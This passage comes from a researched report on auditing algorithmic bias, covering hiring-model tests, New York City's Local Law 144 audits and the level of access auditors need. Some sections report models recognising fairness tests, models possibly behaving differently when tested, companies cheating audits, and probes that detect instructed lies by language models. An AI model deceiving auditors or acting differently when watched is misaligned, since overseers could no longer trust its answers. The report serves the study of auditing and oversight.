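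The doctors who reviewed patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. The developer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new prediction target that combined health and cost reduced its measure of the bias by 84%.

The researchers needed unusual access to find all this. The hospital's records gave them an outcome other than the one the algorithm predicted, and knowing the algorithm's target let them explain the disparity. Sending test cases would not have been enough, because two invented patients with different races and identical insurance claims would have received identical scores. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting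 the wrong thing" and argues that audits should identify who chose a system's objective and which proxies it relies on. A law could require organisations to disclose the target in a single sentence, but checking whether the target was a good one would still require outcome records, which are usually much more sensitive.

### Matched-pair tests of hiring models

A matched-pair test compares two applications that are identical except for a detail that signals a group, usually the name. Economists first used such tests on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

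Paired testing suits language models because an auditor can submit thousands of résumés at little cost. The résumés in each pair differ in only one detail, so she can attribute a systematic difference in the model's decisions to that detail. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such tests the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, but notes that it is still expensive to build dozens of résumé variants for each type of job and repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

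Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of profiles each, with a Black-sounding name on one profile and a white-sounding name on the other. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each profile. Most pairs got the same answer twice, so only the remaining pairs contribute to the gap between the two "yes" rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. That is a margin of about 0.3 points either way, compared with about 0.9 for two unrelated groups of the same size if the model said yes to half the candidates.

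The other models, all released in 2024 or later, showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Most of the later models tested for gender bias favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first reversed the bias and have since begun to remove it, but the study compared finished models and did not test which part of their training made the difference.

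A gap can also be small even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), and most of these differences cancelled out. Some might be reactions to particular names rather than to race. An auditor could check by swapping one white name for another and counting how often the answer changed. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which used nearly a million résumé summaries, similarly reports that small differences in how models described candidates with different names made later hiring decisions less consistent.

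A different kind of decision can show bias in a different direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version got the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in their descriptions of the candidates, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers tested the two influences separately on a smaller set of résumés, the gendered descriptions affected the estimate in all eight combinations tested, while the name, title and pronouns raised the man's estimate in only four. An employer could reasonably object that the full gap partly measures how the researchers described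 people.

Evidence that removing names prevents discrimination is mixed. In a test with Japanese-style résumés, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women, that they inferred gender mainly from the name, and that telling them to be neutral did not help. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that models treated groups differently even when résumés were anonymised, and that they could infer group membership from subtle cultural markers. Karvonen and Marks's experiment with college affiliations, described earlier, also suggests that removing names may not be enough.

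### How much the wording matters

The wording around a résumé can create a gap between groups, as Karvonen and Marks showed in their hiring tests, and it can also reverse one. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used language about cultural fit. An auditor who tests a model with her own advertisement may therefore learn little about how it behaves with the employer's.

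Rephrasing the instructions seems to matter less, at least in recent models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Two rewordings had almost no effect on the racial gap in hiring when the researchers compared names on the same applications. The rewordings had at first appeared to reverse the gap because the Black and white candidates in that part of the experiment had different applications.

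The main part of the study included 36 planned comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, an auditor who made 36 independent comparisons of a perfectly fair system, using the usual 5% threshold for each, would have about an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. The estimated effect of the order in which candidates appeared was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same ranking task, although the data were not sufficient to establish that it was larger.

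Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their test could detect bias. They planted a disparity of 0.50 positions in some rankings and measured 0.48. Planted disparities of 0.10 or less were too small to detect reliably. They had enough hiring data to rule out a ranking penalty above 0.052 positions, but in emergency care a penalty of up to about 0.23 could have gone unnoticed. An auditor who reports finding no bias should also publish how large a bias the test could have missed, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the system is fair or the test was too weak to detect bias.

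Obvious tests can fail for another reason. When the models ranked identical applications with different names side by side, they tied the candidates every time. When asked what the request was for, they usually said it was a fairness test. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. The ties therefore don't show how the models treat race when candidates' qualifications differ, as they usually do.

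Different bias tests may not measure the same thing. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of ten bias tests on ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Tests that forced a choice between equal candidates mostly favoured women, while tests based on free writing showed traditional stereotypes. A buyer who picks the model with the best score on one test may therefore be picking a model that merely suits that test. An employer would probably learn most from a test that uses its own job advertisements, instructions and selection threshold.

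### When a gap is not unlawful discrimination

A measured gap is usually the start of a legal argument. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, a practice with unequal results can be lawful if the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparity that the employer refused to adopt. EU law similarly allows a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

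For the invented lender, the 28-point gap in approvals would raise the question of whether postcodes help predict repayment. If they don't, the lender could drop them and the gap would disappear, since both groups have the same incomes and debts. If they do, a court would have to weigh the benefit of better predictions against the harm. The auditor can measure the gap from approvals alone, but she needs repayment records to test whether postcodes are predictive.

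Matched pairs come closer to showing that a system treats people differently because of race or sex, which US law calls disparate treatment. But the applicants are fictitious, so a claimant would still have to connect the result to a real decision. For example, Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models with their own instructions, not a product that an employer was using. Lawsuits can connect such test results to real decisions. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

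That same month, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the department would presume that selection procedures are job-related and would hold employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced Title VII's bans on unequal treatment and on unjustified unequal results without finding a conflict between them, according to Husch Blackwell. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines had reached the White House for review by October. The agency projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027, according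 to the National Law Review.

Title VII would still apply if the guidelines were rescinded. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their results, because they could still be liable for unequal ones. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but a ratio of 0.7 would no longer be backed by a federal guideline. An applicant who relied on such a ratio in court would therefore depend more on statistical evidence and on whether the judge found the employer's justification convincing.

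## New York City's published bias audits

Some employers in New York City will still have to publish impact ratios under Local Law 144 if federal agencies withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The resulting audits offer a rare chance to see what outsiders learn when a government makes bias audits compulsory and public.

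### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

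The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The summary must state how many applicants were in each group and how many there were whose group was unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

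The law sets no passing score for an audit. The city's rules include an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.33, though it is based on only 16 men and 12 women. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any specific action in response to their results. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, unless a separate discrimination law prohibited it.

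The audits do not have to cover age or disability, and they do not test security. The city does not approve auditors, who only have to be independent of the employer and the vendor. The city took its list of racial and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the EEOC goes ahead, the city may need to write its own list.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so on paper an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500.

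### The employer decides which tools count

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 45% on a recruiter's rating and 15% on a written test, the software is exempt. It would still be exempt if the score and the rating counted equally. Tools that search résumé databases or invite people to apply are also exempt, because the people they assess have not yet applied for a specific job.

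*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that industry lobbying shaped this definition, based on research into the public comments on the draft rules. Employers decide whether their own tools meet it, and nobody has to approve their decision. If an outsider finds no audit on an employer's website, the employer may have broken the law, judged its tool exempt, or used no tool.

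Wright and colleagues called this problem "null compliance" in an earlier study. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Wright's team searched systematically for audits and candidate notices and found only 13 of each. They could not treat the shortage as evidence that employers were breaking the law, because employers had so much freedom to decide that the law did not apply to them.

The 13 audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. But the published audits may come disproportionately from employers with good results, because an employer that expects a bad result has the most to gain from deciding that its tool is exempt. A fifth of the ratios also had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

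### Searching for the audits

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law. They searched periodically for 18 months, starting when the law took effect in July 2023. They knew of no public register, so they looked through careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and searched the web by keyword. One audit on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the documents and extracting the data.

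They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits published up to early November 2024. Each audit covered one tool and, if the report specified it, one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. These figures don't show how many companies broke the law, since much of that software may be exempt and some of the companies may not hire in the city.

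Some published audits also disappeared from the web. Some employers replaced the old year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could check its data. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers that stopped using a tool would not have needed a new audit, but the reports rarely include enough information to tell whether that happened.

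In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they could not identify the job. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

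In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. This fits the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can contain many ratios. One of the city's model audits has 23, and the only one below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Some of the low ratios in real audits probably also result from small groups.

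### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and the impact ratio leaves out those who don't. Suppose an employer's tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assesses 200 people of unknown sex and selects 40 of them. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions about the sex of those 200 people.

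| The 200 people of unknown sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| Half men and half women, with 20 of each selected | 47.3% | 40.0% | 0.85 |
| All men | 45.0% | 42.0% | 0.93 |
| All women | 50.0% | 38.3% | 0.77 |
| The 40 selected all men, the 160 rejected all women | 51.9% | 36.2% | 0.70 |

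The last two rows are unlikely, but an auditor who has only the published figures can't rule them out. She also wouldn't know that the tool selected 40 of the 200 people who didn't state their sex, because the employer has to publish only the size of that group. The number selected would be useful because it gives a selection rate of 20%, compared with 46% among people who stated their sex, which suggests that the two groups differ in some important way.

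Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that everyone in the unknown group belonged to whichever group they were examining:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

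They then divided each result by the selection rate of the most selected group. For example, one of the city's model audits gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, based on 170 selected out of 390, and leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. By this method, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing people all belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The second estimate is more realistic, but it also depends on a guess, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

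The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids inferred data in these audits, so auditors may not fill gaps in demographic data by guessing people's race from names or addresses. The ban avoids the errors that guessing can introduce, but it leaves employers little reason to collect more data. An employer with too little demographic data can use another employer's data or test data.

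### Other people's data and invented data

The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, who may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, but it can hide the results at any one employer. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine of them select half of each group, while the tenth selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. Across all ten, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5.

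Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found "silent duplicates", reports that appeared to repeat the same results without disclosure. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on the same analyses. The rules may allow this, but such reports are not independent evidence about each employer.

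Test data caused different problems. About 16% of the reports used it, 75% used records of real applicants, and it was unclear which the rest used. The city sets no standards for test data and asks only for an explanation of where it came from. Some auditors generated random scores for imaginary applicants, which can't show how the tool scores real people. In another case, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

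The scoring rate can also be misleading, because employers seldom set their cut-off at the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores and reporting the cut-offs that employers use.

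Much of this is legal. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore follow the rules closely and still produce an audit from which readers learn little about the employer that paid for it.

### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least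 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these included doubts about the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had rarely used its own investigation procedures or the technical experts available to it in another city office. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and did about a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

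The department took the 32 companies from Cornell University's and the ACLU's published lists of employers with audits. Its review therefore could not find any employer that had committed the more serious violation of failing to publish a required audit.

The department relied on complaints about other employers, but the complaint system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department's records would therefore have undercounted complaints even if many people had called.

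Candidates also have trouble knowing when they have grounds to complain. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks them for the name and type of the tool, but an employer that illegally gives no notice has told them neither. Even a lawful notice need not name the tool. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

The department's then commissioner had described some of these difficulties to the City Council before the Comptroller's report appeared. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not received many complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

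In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised changes should improve its reviews of published audits but will do little about employers that publish nothing.

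### Enforcement in 2026

The department became more aggressive in January 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' fees, not hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

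By November the department had more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Even so, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

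### A public record or false assurance

Supporters of the law can point out that it created a working audit practice. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), the founder and the lead data scientist of the auditing company Eticas, describe collecting the published audits, identifying good practices and building software to automate compliance. They have a product to sell, but they also want other cities and states to learn from the law's limitations, including problems with its metrics and the reliability of its data.

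The law also produced the evidence for most of the criticism. Employers had to publish counts as well as ratios, so outsiders could calculate how much the missing data mattered. The Comptroller could check the city's review of the audits because they were public. Researchers were also able to find random numbers in an audit, which few other disclosure laws would have made possible.

Critics reply that the audits give false reassurance. When the law took effect, headlines said companies would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.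 The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

For job applicants and companies buying software, the critics have the better case. Someone who reads a single audit usually can't tell whether it describes the employer that posted it, and a ratio of 0.9 may reflect the choice of data more than the tool. The defence is stronger for researchers, who can compare many audits and look for missing information. But only 31 organisations' reports are available, and most of those organisations probably chose to treat their tools as covered by the law. The reports are therefore too few and too selective to show how hiring software affects applicants across the city.

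Employers also have little reason to publish. An audit with a low ratio could help a rejected candidate who sues, while an employer that decides its tool is exempt runs little risk of the city checking. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public, machine-readable register. They also want results for people of unknown race or sex, coverage of more groups, such as disabled and older applicants, and more access for auditors. They accept that many of these changes would be hard to make and might still not be enough. One of the easiest would be to publish how many people of unknown race or sex were selected, since employers already have that number.

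Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which applies from October 2027, draws on New York City's but does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must instead give applicants and employees a written notice that includes the tool's trade name and the sources of its data. Courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers will have some reason to test, but they will not have to publish the results.

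## How much access an auditor needs

New York City lets auditors decide how to access a hiring tool, so an auditor can satisfy the law with a spreadsheet of past decisions, without submitting test candidates of her own. Legislators who want to require more have to decide how much access is enough, and computer scientists disagree about that.

### The case for and against black-box audits

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because training data and development records only suggest how the finished model behaves. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and inspecting every part.

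Black-box tests also have practical advantages. The company does not have to show anyone its code or data, and an auditor can test a system before its release, on situations that have not yet arisen. She can keep using the same test after the company replaces the model, as long as the inputs and outputs have the same form. Cen and Alur contrast this with auditing a human hiring process, where she would have to gather everyone involved to judge test applications, and they could hide their real preferences. An AI system's answers match its behaviour in practice only if the company provides answers from the system it really uses and the model does not behave differently during tests, though Cen and Alur describe the match as certain.

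Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter and can't rule out faults in the rest. A company that knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers to them and leave the fault in place. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a chatbot's offensive replies, for example, she won't learn how the model behaves without the filter.

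Their example of a better test concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor with black-box access can compare the answers a chatbot gives to self-declared conservatives and liberals, but she may miss the questions where the answers differ. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still succeed.

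Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't show some things, such as whether the developers acted responsibly or what they intended, which matters in much of US law. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The two groups differ mainly on how much access to ask for beyond queries. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need to see the whole development process, because a test that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each. But companies have also used arguments for black-box testing to resist closer inspection. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

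### What each level of access permits

The table is adapted from a longer list by Casper and colleagues. Each of the first four levels includes everything in the levels above it. "De facto white-box access" is their term for access that lets an auditor run any test on a model but not copy it.

| Access | What the company provides | What the auditor can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Run test sets and matched pairs; search for failures by trial and error |
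| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any test on the model | Calculate which small input changes would affect the output most; read and alter activations; retrain the model |
| White-box | The model itself | Run the same tests on her own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Trace faults to data or design choices; target what the company's own tests missed |

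Retraining matters because developers often train a model to suppress a harmful ability instead of removing it. A small amount of further training can bring the ability back, showing the auditor that it was never removed.

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other four levels. Documents alone don't let an auditor test the model, and even white-box access may not show why the developer built it that way. A developer's records can explain a disparity, as the prediction target did in the health-care case, and suggest what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people rated the outputs used for training, the model may have picked up that group's biases.

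### Measuring what access is worth

The debate mostly rested on arguments and separate examples until Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of access in three audit tasks. They also varied data and computing power, two other resources an auditor might ask for. If these could replace access, an auditor could negotiate for them instead when a company is reluctant to give access.

For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They first gave the probe only a model's final output, then added the raw score or probabilities, and then the internal layers one by one, starting with the one closest to the output. They also varied the number of queries and, as a proxy for computing power, the number of parameters in the probe. They trained the probe 64 times for each combination and tested it on cases that were not in its training data.

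This method requires a researcher who already knows the right answers and has full access to the models, so an auditor could not use it in a real audit. Its results are also a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries and their answers.

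More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

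The result for computing power probably matters less in practice. The probe needed computing power to learn how to estimate a gap from more than a thousand other models, whereas an auditor of one lender can subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. With 100 queries, half from each group, and approval rates near 50%, her estimate of the gap would be off by about 8 percentage points on average. With 10,000 queries, it would be off by about 0.8 points. For this kind of audit, a lender that refuses to show its model but answers 10,000 queries honestly has given the auditor most of what she needs.

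### Detecting a switched answer

The second task no longer assumed that the company was honest. When the company received a query, it instead reported the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. For example, if the invented lender's model refuses an applicant with a score of −0.4, the lender reports the result for a similar applicant who scores 0.4, and the auditor sees a plausible "approve".

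The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had access to only the final decision, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last internal layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of it that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe had access to more than the decision.

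Even with every layer, these gains raise the average to only about 0.69, so full access made cheating detectable but far from obvious. The result also depends on how carefully the company cheats. When the researchers picked the most similar input without matching the confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection, because the substitutes lay unusually close to the decision boundary. But the simulated company always handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. The researchers expect activations to be harder to fake than a decision, but they did not test a company that tried to fake them.

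### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four openly available language models, which had answered whether simple statements were true or false. Some had been told to answer truthfully and others to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie. An auditor might want such a test because a model's own account of its decisions can be false, as the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks showed.

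The probe scored 0.92 on average with 100 transcripts and the layer closest to the output, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. The 0.90 score relied on grey-box access, because the probe also used the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. With the text alone, the score was 0.86. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. Scores differed widely between models, as the table of AUROC scores for the largest probe shows.

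| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Qwen, access to one internal layer helped the audit far more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. For Gemma the two helped about equally, and for Mistral the transcripts helped more. A law that set one level of access for all language models would therefore give some auditors more access than they need and others too little.

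The probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lie. With all the training data and access to every layer, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. When a model lied by choosing the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. When a probe had access to internal layers, more training data usually made its results on new kinds of lie slightly worse.

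One likely reason is that the activations reflected the whole prompt, including the instruction to deceive. The probe may have learned partly to recognise that instruction, which would be missing if a model deceived people without being told to. A score of 99% on a benchmark of instructed lies is therefore little evidence that an auditor would catch uninstructed ones.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This seems right for the bias audits in this inventory, where a guaranteed number of queries would often be more useful than access to the model's parameters. But extra queries can't replace deeper access when the auditor suspects the answers are false. The researchers studied only three tasks, two of them on tiny models, so the exact trade-offs should not go into a statute.

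### Changing how a model represents gender or race

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) argues that looking inside a model is useful for auditing bias, even if the outputs contain what an auditor needs to estimate a gap between groups, because the auditor has to choose which inputs to test. A model may ignore the word "female" and still react to hundreds of other words that it associates with women.

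Their method changes the concept inside the model instead of in the text. The researchers first run texts with varying amounts of gendered language through the model and find the direction in its activations that best corresponds to gender, which is called a steering vector. They then give the model an application that does not mention gender and alter its activations at one layer:

new activations = activations with their gender component removed + λ × steering vector

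They vary λ from −1 (the masculine end of the model's range) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (the feminine end), then fit a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope is how much the decision changes when λ rises by one, and it should be near zero if gender doesn't affect the decisions.

The researchers applied the method to small open models in four simulated tasks: judging defendants, scoring credit, admitting students and answering medical questions. In admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than one percentage point, whichever method they used. These small differences are reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless.

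For credit scoring, the models classified 1,000 real German loan profiles, and the two methods often gave different results. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model predicted bad credit for women than for men. A negative number means it did so more often for men.

| Model | Gender stated in the application | Only the most one-sided names | Names at least 90% one sex | Steering vector from gendered language | Steering vector from a second dataset |
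|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found little wrong with Llama. The steering test suggested a much stronger dependence on gender, and so did a follow-up in which the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names. They used US birth records to find how often parents gave each name to girls. For the names most strongly associated with one gender, the gap came close to the steering result.

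The steering test also disturbed the rest of the model's reasoning less than adding names did. The researchers estimated what share of the variation in predictions came from each of the other factors, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

The results for race were less clear. In the court task, the only evidence was a sentence spoken by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching the dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while the steering test gave a slope of 19.7. With a steering vector from another dataset, however, the slope fell to 4.6. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points, although the steering tests indicated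 the opposite bias. Perhaps developers had trained the models to be careful when race is mentioned, but the study did not test this.

### Is internal sensitivity discrimination?

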